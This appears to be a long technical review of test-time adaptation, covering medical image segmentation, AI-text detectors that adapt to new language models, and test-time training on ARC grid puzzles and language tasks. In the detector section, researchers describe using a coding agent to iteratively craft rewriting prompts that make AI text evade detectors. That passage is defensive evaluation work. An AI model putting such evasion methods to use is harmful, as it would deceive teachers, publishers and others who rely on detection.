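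Their explanation is that the shift had already moved many tumour patches across the network's decision boundary, and entropy minimisation then made the network more confident in calling the whole mixed group normal. The hospital would have had trouble noticing the problem in advance, because a network that calls 85 per cent of patches normal might be right if the hospital's patients are healthier.

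Averages can hide such failures. TENT raised the network's average accuracy over all pairs of hospitals from 87.4 to 87.9 per cent, but on a substantial fraction of the pairs accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance. Nielen and colleagues changed the loss so that each predicted class counts equally, however many patches the network assigns to it. Average accuracy then rose to 96.5 per cent, and accuracy did not collapse on any pair.

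Segmentation makes the imbalance worse because, as *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) explains, the loss adds up thousands of pixel decisions, and in many scans most of the pixels are background. If a lesion covers 3 per cent of an image, a model that confidently labels every pixel as background has almost no entropy and gets 97 per cent of the pixels right, but its Dice score for the lesion is zero.

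TENT didn't collapse this way in the benchmark, but there are signs of a milder collapse. For the whole tumour region in brain MRI, it lowered Dice from 0.747 to 0.729, and 13 of the other 19 methods also lowered it. Yu and colleagues suggest that confidence-based methods concentrate on the bright core and shrink the mask around the faint swelling at its edge. On liver CT, TENT improved Dice but worsened HD95 from 13.9 to 23.1, so whether it helped depends on the metric.

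### Learning rate, steps and layers

In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), the learning rate and the stopping point were the most critical settings. Entropy minimisation first lowered the error on corrupted photographs, but the model always collapsed after enough passes over the data. The same was true of Rusak and colleagues' own method, which trains the model on its own predicted labels with a loss that tolerates some wrong labels.

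The choice of layers to update also matters. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, an unadapted 50-layer network had an error score of 69.5, measured relative to an older network. Rusak and colleagues' method lowered this to 60.2 by updating the last layer, 51.5 by updating all 22.6 million weights, and 48.9 by updating only about 5,300 scale and shift parameters. For a vision transformer, a different type of network, updating everything gave a lower error (43.5) than updating a few small layers (51.8), although this experiment also used a different loss.

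With labelled data, an engineer routinely tries several settings and keeps the most accurate. At a new hospital there are no labels, so the engineer has to use a substitute for accuracy, such as low entropy or consistency (whether the model gives the same answer for slightly altered copies of an image). Yu and colleagues warn that both signals fluctuate under shift and lead to unstable results across hospitals. They raise this as a problem for future research and did not measure it. They also don't state how they chose the settings for their own twenty methods.

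### Selecting settings without labels

In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of choosing adaptation settings on photographs. They tested seven methods on five datasets, with at least eight combinations of settings for each method that had settings to tune. On corrupted images from 100 classes, the unadapted network was right 53.6 per cent of the time. TENT raised this to 60.2 per cent when the settings were chosen using the test labels, but lowered it to 5.3 per cent with the settings that gave the lowest entropy.

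TENT already minimises entropy, so the setting with the lowest entropy is often one where the model has collapsed. Selecting settings by consistency worked well for TENT, which reached 59.6 per cent, but AdaContrast, which itself trains for consistency, reached only 38.0 when 64.4 was possible. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend judging a method by a signal that it doesn't optimise. This usually came within a few points of the best result, but was less reliable in harder conditions.

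Longer use was one of those conditions. When they chose TENT's settings on a different dataset, accuracy on a single pass through the test images was again 59.6 per cent. When the stream repeated the images ten times, settings chosen the same way gave 28.7 per cent, while the best available settings gave 60.4 per cent. A hospital that validated its settings over a week could therefore see the model fail over a few months.

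MEMO was the only method that worked well with every selection strategy. It adapts the model to several altered copies of one image, makes a prediction, and resets the model before the next image, as Sun and colleagues did in their cautious version. On the 100-class images, every strategy brought it within two points of its best accuracy, 61.3 per cent. But it ran about ten times slower than the other methods.

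Resetting stops errors from accumulating, but it doesn't make each update helpful. On DomainNet-126, which contains pictures in styles such as paintings and sketches, MEMO with its best settings scored 54.0 per cent, below the unadapted model's 54.7.

The selection strategies that worked consistently all used some form of supervision. With 100 labelled test images, the chosen settings usually came within one point of the best. Checking accuracy on the original training distribution was a reliable way to detect collapsed models, but it rarely led to the best settings. Both methods are harder to use in medicine. For segmentation, an expert has to outline every labelled image, and the benchmark's liver and brain tumour tests have fewer than 100 cases in total. Hospitals may also be unable to share the original scans for privacy reasons.

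*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports a more optimistic result. After adaptation, models' accuracy on new data tends to rise linearly with their accuracy on the original data, and the rate at which pairs of models agree follows a similar line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. On CIFAR-10-C, this method selected models within one point of the best. It still requires labelled data from the original distribution, which is consistent with Cygert and colleagues' conclusion that some supervision is necessary.

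Later work supports the diagnosis more than the remedy of resetting the model after each image. *EviATTA* (2026), also on medical segmentation, argues that entropy and consistency are unreliable under shift and asks experts for a small amount of guidance. But Nielen and colleagues avoided collapse without resetting after each image, so resetting may not be the only safeguard. Their method still has one setting, which controls how quickly it forgets earlier predictions. On ImageNet-C streams with long runs of the same class, changing this setting from 0.9 to 0.99 raised accuracy from 38.2 to 46.8 per cent.

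### The case for simple methods

Rusak and colleagues argue that simple methods work if researchers validate them properly. They chose their settings on four types of corruption, then used them unchanged on fifteen others. Entropy minimisation lowered the 50-layer network's error score from 76.7 to 51.6, compared with 53.5 for TENT with its developers' settings. The same settings lowered the error rate on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects from 63.8 to 56.1 per cent. Self-training also helped on breast tissue from new hospitals.

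They also report that it did not help on two collections that mix many kinds of shift, and that it made the model's confidence less accurate. On corrupted photographs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2.3 to 10.6 points. This matters if a doctor uses the model's confidence to decide which scans to check.

Adaptation can increase errors even in a large model trained on extra data. Rusak and colleagues tested a network with 480 million parameters that had learned from 300 million additional images. On infographics, adaptation raised its error rate from 77.9 to 94.3 per cent, while the error rate of a network with 26 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet, fell from 89.6 to 85.1 per cent. They suspect that adaptation fails when the initial predictions are too poor to learn from, but the smaller network improved despite starting with a higher error rate.

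The medical benchmark partly supports their case. TENT, one of the simplest of the twenty methods, raised Dice on six of the seven tasks, and the average gain across all seven was about 0.025. Dice fell on gland tissue, but this doesn't refute their case because better settings might have prevented the drop.

It is less clear what a hospital could validate on. Rusak and colleagues' held-out corruptions resembled the ones in the test, but labelled scans held out from one hospital may not show a developer whether adaptation will work at another. In Nielen and colleagues' experiments, the same network adapted well to one hospital and stopped detecting tumours at another, so validating at the first would not have revealed the failure at the second.

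## AI-text detectors: adapting as new language models appear

Text from before 2022 is almost certainly human, so developers of AI-text detectors have some labels to work with, whereas a hospital adapting a segmentation network has none for its new scans. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, use this older text as a fixed reference while the writing of language models changes. Zewe (2026), writing for MIT in *Helping AI text detectors keep up with changing conditions*, reports that a commercial detector caught about 27 per cent of disguised AI text, while the adapted detector caught more than 93 per cent.

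### Why a detector misses a new model

Ren and colleagues built their detector by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, on single sentences. It estimates the probability that a human wrote a text and labels the text AI-written if that probability is below 0.5. The human examples come from abstracts of scientific papers. For the AI examples, a language model summarised each abstract and wrote a new one from the summary. Both classes therefore cover the same subjects, so the detector has to rely on style.

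AI recall is the share of AI texts that a detector catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of human texts that it labels as AI-written. When the training and test texts came from the same language model, recall was almost always above 89 per cent. But a detector trained on texts from Llama 3.3 caught only 55 per cent of texts from gpt-oss-120b.

Many rules can separate human text from one model's text. If a model begins sentences with "Furthermore" much more often than people do, a detector can do well in training by looking for that word, but it will miss text from a model that never uses it. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) reports that detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar do badly on text from Llama, which uses the past tense and "it" differently from those two models. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*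 (2026), one detector caught most Gemini text but failed on GPT-5.2, and another did the reverse.

In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), by contrast, a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993 on answers from five other models. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human text. It doesn't depend on the cut-off above which a text is labelled AI-written, so a detector can rank texts fairly well and still miss most AI text. One detector in Ren and colleagues' results had an AUROC of 0.84 but a recall of 47 per cent. Its AUROC was also lower than those in *Detecting the Machine*, so the cut-off explains only part of the disagreement.

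A larger corpus helps mainly with the models it covers. Pangram, a commercial detector trained on millions of texts, was near-perfect on older models, but when GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34 of 100 abstracts that Ren and colleagues generated with the new model. A new version of Pangram in May did much better. Pangram's own test in March had found a recall of 99.5 per cent, and Ren and colleagues don't know why the two results differ.

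### A shift that keeps going

Detectors face continuing shift both from new language models and from people who rewrite AI text until it passes as human. Ren and colleagues simulated this rewriting in rounds. In each round, they released a detector, and a coding agent, Claude Code, searched for a prompt that would make a language model rewrite AI text so that the detector called it human. The agent tried each prompt on 15 abstracts and used the detector's scores to revise it. Once a prompt worked, the researchers used it to rewrite 10,000 abstracts, and they trained the next detector on the text from all earlier rounds.

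The agent needed 10 prompts to evade ordinary detectors in the first round, 15 in the second and 35 in the third. Retraining made evasion harder but didn't prevent it. In the third round, the ordinary detector caught 49.2 per cent of the newly disguised text and the adapted one caught 99 per cent.

The adapted detector had an advantage here because it trained on unlabelled examples of the new disguise before Ren and colleagues tested it. Without those examples, the agent could defeat it too. In practice, the first people to try a new disguise would probably succeed, and the detector would adapt once it had received enough similar texts.

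Most people don't optimise their text against a detector, and detectors lose less accuracy on text like theirs. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, researchers at Epoch AI gave language models five passages by an author to imitate. The detector Pangram missed 10 per cent of the imitations overall and 25 per cent of the scientific ones.

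### Learning from a mixed pile

Ren and colleagues' main method uses positive-unlabelled learning, which needs labelled examples of only one class. The detector trains on known human text and on an unlabelled pile of recent text, some human and some AI-written. Its goal is to

minimise the share of the pile called human, while calling all the known human text human

Suppose 40 per cent of the pile is human-written. If those texts resemble the known human ones, a detector that meets the condition must label at least 40 per cent of the pile as human. It can reach exactly 40 per cent only by labelling every AI text as AI-written, including text from models that are new to it.

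In practice nobody knows that 40 per cent of the pile is human, so the training algorithm, which Saurabh Garg and colleagues published in 2021, estimates the share. It assumes that the texts the detector scores as most human are all human-written. If 20 per cent of the known human texts score above a high cut-off, but only 8 per cent of the pile does, then about 8/20, or 40 per cent, of the pile is human. The algorithm sets aside the most human-looking 40 per cent, treats the rest as AI-written, trains on those provisional labels and repeats, updating all of DistilBERT's weights.

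The method assumes that human writing hasn't changed, that some rule can separate it from AI text, and that the collected text includes enough AI text of the kind the detector will be used on. A second version also trains on labelled text from older language models.

Both versions train on other texts from the same source as the texts they will judge, which makes them close to domain adaptation repeated whenever the source changes. Ren and colleagues also tried the Y-shaped design of Sun and colleagues, which does train on the texts it will judge. They replaced its task of predicting rotations with filling in hidden words, and report that this worked well on disguised text too. The learning rate at test time was 1,000 times the training rate for sentences and 100 times for whole abstracts. A developer facing a new disguise would have no labels to check such a choice against.

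ConDA, an earlier domain adaptation method, also worked when trained on unlabelled text from the language model being tested. It did poorly on models absent from both its labelled and unlabelled data, so adapting the detector to one new model didn't prepare it for the next.

### Training models against test models

The fullest figures come from RAID, a public benchmark that includes text from older language models. Ren and colleagues trained an ordinary detector on each of four models and tested it on all four. They also adapted a detector to each test model, using no labelled AI text. The table gives AI recall and false alarms in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

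| Detector | GPT-2 text | Llama-chat text | MPT text | MPT-chat text | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-2 | 100 (99–100) | 74 (62–90) | 97 (94–99) | 78 (68–90) | 12 (5–26) |
| Trained on Llama-chat | 55 (40–66) | 100 (99–100) | 41 (28–51) | 90 (85–96) | 7 (2–12) |
| Trained on MPT | 85 (78–90) | 47 (38–56) | 99 (99–100) | 42 (24–58) | 3 (1–5) |
| Trained on MPT-chat | 46 (34–67) | 97 (94–100) | 66 (58–76) | 100 (100–100) | 9 (5–21) |
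| Adapted to the test model | 97 (94–99) | 99 (99–100) | 97 (91–99) | 99 (97–100) | next row |
| False alarms after adapting | 10 (4–16) | 5 (3–7) | 3 (2–5) | 13 (3–47) | |

On text from a model they hadn't trained on, the ordinary detectors caught 68 per cent on average, while the adapted detectors caught 98 per cent. The adapted detectors used fewer training texts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain. When the ordinary detector had already trained on text from the model being tested, the adapted detector did up to three points worse.

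Detectors transferred well between the two chat models, although different developers made them. They transferred badly between MPT and its own chat version, so training a model for conversation seems to change its style more than one would expect within a model family.

In a separate test on five Gemini models released at different times, detectors trained on one model still lost accuracy on the others, but less than when the models came from different families. Ren and colleagues think this is because the Gemini models write alike. They trained a simple classifier to tell pairs of language models apart. Among models from different families, detectors transferred better between pairs that the classifier confused more often (a correlation of 0.755). They call this evidence suggestive because individual pairs are noisy.

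### When human writing changes too

Adaptation has two advantages here that it lacked with the medical scans. The question stays the same, since a new language model doesn't change what counts as human writing, and the known human texts give the detector some correct labels. TENT had only its own predictions to learn from, so it could end up labelling every tissue patch normal. A detector that labelled every text human would do as badly as possible on the unlabelled texts, and one that labelled every text AI-written would get all the known human texts wrong.

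A detection service's other advantage is that it receives many texts together, and the AI-written ones resemble each other. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to admit to using AI and noticed that many of the replies contained the words "sincerely apologize". The phrase proves nothing in a single reply, but its repetition across many is suspicious. A teacher with only one essay can't make that comparison.

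The first advantage disappears when the human texts change as well. In another test on RAID, Ren and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of writing and tested them on another:

| False alarms (%) | Ordinary detector | Adapted detector |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts to news | 87 | 86 |
| Books to abstracts | 76 | 33 |
| News to recipes | 90 | 35 |
| Reddit posts to reviews | 88 | 34 |
| Reviews to Reddit posts | 89 | 87 |

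Both kinds of detector caught at least 98 per cent of the AI text, but only because they labelled so much of all the text as AI-written. Adaptation probably didn't fix this because the unlabelled text combined AI text of the new kind with human text of the old kind. In the first row, all the unlabelled news was AI-written, so a detector could meet its training goal perfectly by labelling all news as AI-written.

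Human writing also changes over time. To measure the effect, Ren and colleagues trained detectors as if AI text had become common after 2010 and tested them on abstracts up to 2020. The ordinary detector's false-alarm rate rose from 14.1 to 26.6 per cent over that period. For the adapted detector, they swapped the roles of the two classes and treated AI text as the known class, because a developer can always generate new AI text but can't easily get new text that is certainly human. This detector's false-alarm rate rose only from 9.8 to 10.2 per cent, but it caught less AI text than the ordinary one. When they also gave it labelled human text from 2010, its false-alarm rate rose from 8.9 to 14.1 per cent over the same period.

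This drift can distort research on how much people use AI. A widely used n-gram method by Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written 15.1 per cent of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true figure was close to zero. On abstracts from 2023 and 2025, Ren and colleagues' ordinary detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as their adapted detector did. Pangram's estimate was close to the adapted one, so a broad enough corpus may protect against this kind of drift for now.

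They did not test changes in human and AI writing at the same time, and they warn that someone could deliberately submit misleading texts to corrupt the pile. The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text also limits every detector's accuracy. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. Balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on the two classes, can't exceed (1 + TV)/2. If TV is 0.2, the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent.

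### What adaptation does to false accusations

The Authors Guild warns that writers can lose contracts or their reputations over a false alarm, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. The Guild ran ten of its own articles from before the AI boom through five detectors, and one of them, Sidekicker, labeled every article mostly AI-generated. The Guild believes that even the best detectors should never be the only basis for a decision.

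When only the AI text changed, adaptation did little to reduce false alarms. In the table of training and test models, the false-alarm rate averaged just under 8 per cent for both the ordinary and the adapted detectors. In the third round of the evasion game, the reported accuracies imply rates of 10.6 per cent for the ordinary detectors and 10.2 per cent for the adapted ones.

At the third-round rates, in a class of 100 students where 20 hand in disguised AI essays, the ordinary detector would catch about 10 of the 20 and the adapted one would catch them all. Each would also accuse about 8 honest students. Adaptation lowers the share of accusations that are false from 46 to 29 per cent because the detector catches more cheats, but an honest student is just as likely to be accused as before.

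Pangram, by contrast, made no false alarms in Ren and colleagues' first round but missed most of the disguised text. It judged whole abstracts, which are easier than the single sentences in most of their other tests, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a university that cares most about not accusing honest students could reasonably prefer a detector that misses three quarters of disguised essays to one that flags a tenth of human writing.

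One way to control the risk is to cap the false alarm rate in advance. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* describes a proposal by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas to choose a cap, such as 0.5 per cent, and adjust the detector's cut-off to meet it. Ren and colleagues left their detector's cut-off at 0.5. An adapting detector would need a new cut-off after every update, because the update changes its scores. Setting that cut-off requires human text that resembles what people are writing now, and text written after 2022 is hard to verify as human.

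## Grid puzzles and language tasks: training on a task's own examples

Some tasks come with a few correct answers, so a model can adapt by training on those, whereas TENT learned from its own guesses on the medical scans. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained language models on such answers just before the models had to produce their own. On a collection of visual puzzles, this raised one model's score from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent.

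The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 to test how well a solver picks up new rules. Each puzzle has two to seven example pairs, and the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, or sometimes to two or three. It gets two attempts, and every cell has to be right. There are 400 public training and 400 public validation puzzles, each with its own rule.

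Suppose a puzzle has three input-output pairs, A, B and C. In A's input, a red block is in the middle of the grid, and in the output it is against the left edge. B has a blue block and a green one, and C has a yellow L-shape. These also end up on the left. The rule is "slide everything left". A language model receives the grids as text, with a digit for each colour.

### Making a training set from three pairs

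Ordinary in-context learning puts the example pairs A, B and C into the prompt, followed by the new input. Akyürek and colleagues also train the model on these pairs, using a leave-one-out method. They hold out C and train the model to predict its output from its input, with A and B as the examples, then do the same with B and with A held out. Three pairs give three small puzzles with known answers, or six if each is repeated with its two examples in the opposite order.

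A program then makes altered copies of these small puzzles by rotating or flipping the grids, shifting them by up to four cells, doubling their size and shuffling the colours. Akyürek and colleagues keep at most 250 training puzzles for each real one.

Flipping the sliding puzzle horizontally changes its rule, because the blocks now slide right instead of left. The flipped copy is still a valid puzzle because the program flips all three pairs together, so the examples in the prompt also show blocks sliding right. If the model trained on single pairs without examples, the blocks would slide left in one pair and right in the next, with nothing to explain the difference.

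When A and B are the examples and C is held out, the loss is

L(θ) = −log p(y_B | x_A, y_A, x_B; θ) − log p(y_C | x_A, y_A, x_B, y_B, x_C; θ)

where x and y are the input and output grids of a pair, and p is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the correct output. The first term trains the model to predict B's output after seeing only A. There is no term for A's output, because nobody can infer the rule before seeing at least one pair.

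This loss is much closer to the one that matters than the loss from predicting a photograph's rotation is, because the model practises the rule it needs for the new input. But it can still mislead. If every block in the three pairs starts nearer to the left edge than to the right, "slide to the nearest side" fits the pairs just as well as "slide left", and the training doesn't help the model tell the two rules apart.

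### One adapter per puzzle, then a vote

Akyürek and colleagues train a new LoRA adapter of rank 128 for each puzzle and discard it before the next. With an eight-billion-parameter model, 100 puzzles take about 12 hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor, or roughly seven minutes each.

The adapted model then solves several versions of the real puzzle: the original, two rotations and three flips, each with the example pairs in two different orders. The program undoes the rotations and flips in the answers and keeps up to three of the most common answers from each version. It then submits the two most common of those as its two attempts.

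Answers from any single version were mediocre, and those from the diagonally flipped version were the worst. Voting across versions did much better, scoring almost as high as picking the correct answer whenever the model had produced it.

### What each part contributes

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method with a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 80 validation puzzles, 20 from each of four levels of difficulty. They report that the model solved 5 per cent of the puzzles without an update and 29 per cent with TTT. The unadapted model had the example pairs in its prompt, so the comparison is fair. Changing one part at a time had these effects:

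| Change to the method | Fewer puzzles solved | Share of solved puzzles lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pairs in place of leave-one-out puzzles | 11 | 38 |
| No transformed copies in training | 16 | 55 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 7 | 24 |

The shares in the last column are correct only if the full method solved 29 puzzles. But 29 per cent of 80 is 23 puzzles, so the reported accuracies may be counts, in which case the method solved 36 per cent. Either way, the model solved nearly six times as many puzzles with TTT.

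The contradictory flips described above may explain part of the drop in score from training on single pairs. Akyürek and colleagues also tried computing the loss on only the held-out output, rather than the example outputs as well, which lowered the score from 29 to 26.

Model size made less difference after TTT than before it. A three-billion-parameter model did better than the one-billion-parameter model before adaptation, but the two performed equally well afterward. The comparison used 80 puzzles, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

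Across the 400 validation puzzles, TTT raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score by 28.8 points, to 47.1 per cent. The better-known result of 53.0 per cent comes from applying the same method to a model that another team had trained for a system called BARC. That model had scored 39.3 per cent with the other team's own form of test-time training, so the 13.7-point difference is the advantage of one adaptation method over another. At the time, GPT-4o scored 9 per cent from a prompt alone.

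Combining the adapted BARC model with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles raised the score to 61.9 per cent, about the same as the average person's 60.2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 contests on these puzzles also relied on test-time training.

### What was tuned to the puzzles

Before any test-time update, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama models on program-generated puzzles, about 600,000 in each version of the training set. Many came from programs that produce new grids for the rules of the 400 training puzzles. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote another 6,426 generators. The validation puzzles have different rules, but by then the models had been trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles in the same format, with coloured grids and a few examples of a hidden rule.

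Models fine-tuned on different mixtures of these synthetic puzzles scored about the same before TTT but differed considerably after it. Removing the rotations and other geometric changes from the fine-tuning data lowered the final score, and adding the puzzles from GPT-4's generators lowered it by 5 per cent. A developer who picked a base model by its score before TTT could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

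Akyürek and colleagues also chose the transformations and the learning rate using the 80 development puzzles, which are among the 400 they used for the final score. They acknowledge that this may have biased the result.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, measured how much earlier training on other puzzles contributes to a network's score. They used two small networks, VARC and TRM, neither of which had been trained on internet data. They trained each network with or without a first stage on the 400 training puzzles, and then separately on the examples of each validation puzzle. Across the settings they tried, TRM's best score was 19.6 per cent without the first stage and 37.5 per cent with it, while VARC's was 35.5 per cent without it and 40.0 per cent with it.

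VARC's result is surprising because a network that starts each puzzle from random weights can learn only from that puzzle's examples. VARC still depends on choices made for this family of tasks. It treats a puzzle as a picture to be turned into another picture, trains on rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies, and votes over those copies. Its best scores also took about 300,000 training presentations for a typical puzzle with three pairs. Using a twentieth as many always lowered the score, by a median of 6.1 points, but took about a tenth of the computing time or less.

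Increasing the number of transformed versions of each puzzle from 51 to 1,001, while holding the number of presentations fixed, improved TRM in nine of ten comparisons but VARC in only three. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each configuration once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Most language tasks have no equivalent of these transformations. A grid turned on its side is still a good puzzle, but reversing the words of a question about dates produces nonsense, and swapping "before" for "after" changes the answer. Making altered copies of a language task requires knowing which changes leave its answers correct, and those changes differ for each task.

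Programming offers a closer case, since the same problem can be solved in Python or Java. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, trained models on a problem's solutions in four programming languages and then asked for the solution in a fifth. On 100 combinations of problem and language, one model went from 28 to 30 per cent correct and another from 29 to 27. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The solutions contained the right algorithm, but a few training steps on them didn't help the models write it in another language.

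### Ten examples of a language task

Akyürek and colleagues also tested the leave-one-out method without transformations on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language tasks that includes questions about dates, sarcasm and the order of adjectives. For each task, they gave the model ten solved examples and trained an adapter on small tasks made from those ten, with some examples in the prompt and others to predict. The model then answered new questions of the same kind.

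The model was right 40.9 per cent of the time with no examples, 50.5 with ten examples in the prompt, and 57.8 when it also trained on them. The scores are averages over five random choices of the ten examples, with standard errors of about 0.2 points, so the gain of 7.3 points is well outside the noise. It was very uneven across tasks:

| Change from TTT, in points | Number of tasks | Tasks in this group |
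|---|---|---|
| Gain of 5 or more | 9 | Closing brackets in the right order, humorous misspellings of names, adjective order, sarcasm, dates |
| Gain of 2 to 5 | 3 | Counting objects, tracking three or five swapped objects |
| Less than 2 either way | 13 | Arithmetic, logical deduction, sorting words, navigation |
| Loss of 2 to 5 | 1 | Questions about a table of penguins |
| Loss of 5 or more | 1 | Evaluating expressions such as "not (True and False)" |

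Accuracy rose most, by 20 to 50 points, on tasks including Dyck Languages (brackets) and Ruin Names (misspelled names). It fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent on Boolean Expressions (logical expressions).

Most of the tasks whose scores stayed level take several steps to solve. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so the examples could show what kind of answer to give but not how to work it out. This doesn't explain every result, because tracking seven swapped objects also takes several steps, and the score on that task rose by at least five points.

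A user would have trouble spotting the drop on logical expressions in advance. Because the examples are solved, the user could in principle train on some and test on the rest, which the hospitals in the previous cases couldn't do. But a drop of 5.3 points is about one extra mistake in every 19 questions, and the user has only ten examples to split between training and testing.

Akyürek and colleagues pooled the examples from many tasks and trained one shared adapter on all of them. Compared with a separate adapter for each task, the shared adapter solved seven fewer ARC puzzles but did better on BIG-Bench Hard.

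Part of the reason may be how much the tasks have in common. BIG-Bench Hard has three versions of the swapped-objects task and three of logical deduction, which differ only in the number of objects, so practice on one should help with the others. All its tasks also ask for short answers in ordinary language. ARC puzzles share a format too, but the base model had already learned it from synthetic puzzles. It still has to learn each puzzle's rule, and a single adapter would have to store "slide left" for one puzzle and an incompatible rule for the next.

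Results from Schwoebel and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained one adapter on a group of tasks and tested it on different tasks of the same kind. Training on 200 ARC puzzles raised accuracy only from 3 to 5 per cent. List Functions is a collection of tasks in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. An adapter trained on 128 of these tasks got 40 per cent on new ones, compared with 6 per cent for an adapter trained on the same tasks with wrong answers. But training on 21 algorithms, such as sorting and searching graphs, gave no gain on eight others. The researchers attribute the difference to whether the tasks share a skill, although the model did so badly on the eight algorithms that a small gain would have been hard to detect.

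### Training on wrong answers

An adapter might help simply because it makes the model more used to grids, or better at producing output in the right format. To test this, Schwoebel and colleagues repeated the per-task training with randomised outputs, keeping the inputs and the structure of the examples the same. If familiarity with the format were enough, much of the gain should have remained.

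They used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, with weights stored at low precision to save memory, on three collections of tasks:

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Short training | Long training | Trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, 40 puzzles | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| List Functions, 60 tasks | 35 | 66 | 69 | 3 |
| Classic algorithms, 29 tasks | 9 | 13 | 17 | 4 |

On ARC, the difference between right and wrong answers is about three puzzles out of 40. A repeat with two random seeds gave 11 per cent against 4, a difference in the same direction but still small. List Functions provides much stronger evidence, with a gap of 66 points.

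Training on the wrong answers removed nearly all of the ability the model had on List Functions before training. A model that adapts to a user's examples will therefore also adapt to the user's mistakes. All the outputs in this test were random, so a few random errors would probably do less damage.

Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that the model learns each task's real rule. Their test with random outputs rules out format as the main cause, but it also removes every general regularity, such as output lists usually containing numbers from the input. Correct examples from other tasks would have kept those regularities and left out only the rule, and their shared adapters come close to this comparison. On ARC, training on other puzzles' examples gave almost no improvement, which supports their conclusion. On List Functions, the shared adapter's 40 per cent suggests that a good part of what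 the model learns applies to many rules.

The same kind of per-task training failed on 221 visual puzzles in which the model had to work out which concept separated two groups of photographs. Accuracy was 46 per cent before training, 48 after it and 52 after training on wrong answers, all close to chance. In this test, Schwoebel and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged vision network. If the network's features didn't represent the concept, training the classifier on the examples could not have added it.

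### Were the tasks out-of-distribution?

Akyürek and colleagues conclude that TTT greatly improves few-shot learning on out-of-distribution tasks. Whether ARC puzzles are out-of-distribution depends on which model's training data they are compared with. They are unlike most of the text Llama was first trained on. But the model that adapts at test time has already been fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles. For that model, a validation puzzle has a new rule in a very familiar format, much like a new text-rearranging rule for the spreadsheet assistant whose makers tuned it on such rules.

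The ablations can't answer this question because they all use puzzles from the same validation set. But they show that much of the gain depends on knowledge of the puzzle family. Without the transformed copies, the method fails on more than half of the puzzles it had solved, and those copies help only because someone knew that rotating or recolouring a puzzle gives another valid puzzle.

The 7.3-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard is better evidence that the method can work without such help, because it needed no transformations. However, Akyürek and colleagues tuned the learning rate, adapter size and number of steps separately for the language tasks. The experiment therefore shows that leave-one-out training can be tuned to a second family of tasks, but not how well settings tuned to puzzles would work on language. Large gains also don't show that a task was unfamiliar. The model already answered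 two fifths of the questions correctly without seeing an example, and the tasks had been public for years.

The combined system that scored 61.9 per cent on ARC's public validation set scored 47.5 per cent on puzzles that ARC's organisers keep hidden. Akyürek and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop to a distribution shift between the two sets. Some of it could also come from tuning the method on 80 of the public puzzles, or from public puzzles appearing in Llama's original training data, a possibility they raise themselves. Without the same system's score on the hidden puzzles before adaptation, we can't tell whether TTT helped less there or the puzzles were just harder. A cleaner test would control what the base model is trained on, for instance by withholding some operations from its training puzzles and then testing it on puzzles that need them.

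## Puzzles built from operations missing in training

To control the training data, Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, trained models from scratch on 14 grid rules and tested them on seven others. Test-time training, which Ouellette calls test-time fine-tuning, solved 10 per cent of the test puzzles, while a system that searches for programs solved 80 per cent. But when Ouellette restored the adapted model's usual pretraining and the transformed copies of the puzzles, it solved 90 per cent.

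### Searching for a program

Program synthesis searches for a program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs, then runs it on the new input. A model adapted by TTT produces the output grid directly, without an explicit rule. *ARC Prize 2025* treats the two as versions of the same process, with the adapted weights acting as the program.

Ouellette's programs use a small language of 34 basic elements, made for grid puzzles. Giving every filled cell the colour 2 takes four instructions: mark the blank cells, choose 0 for those and 2 for the rest, delete the marks from memory, and write the chosen colours into the grid.

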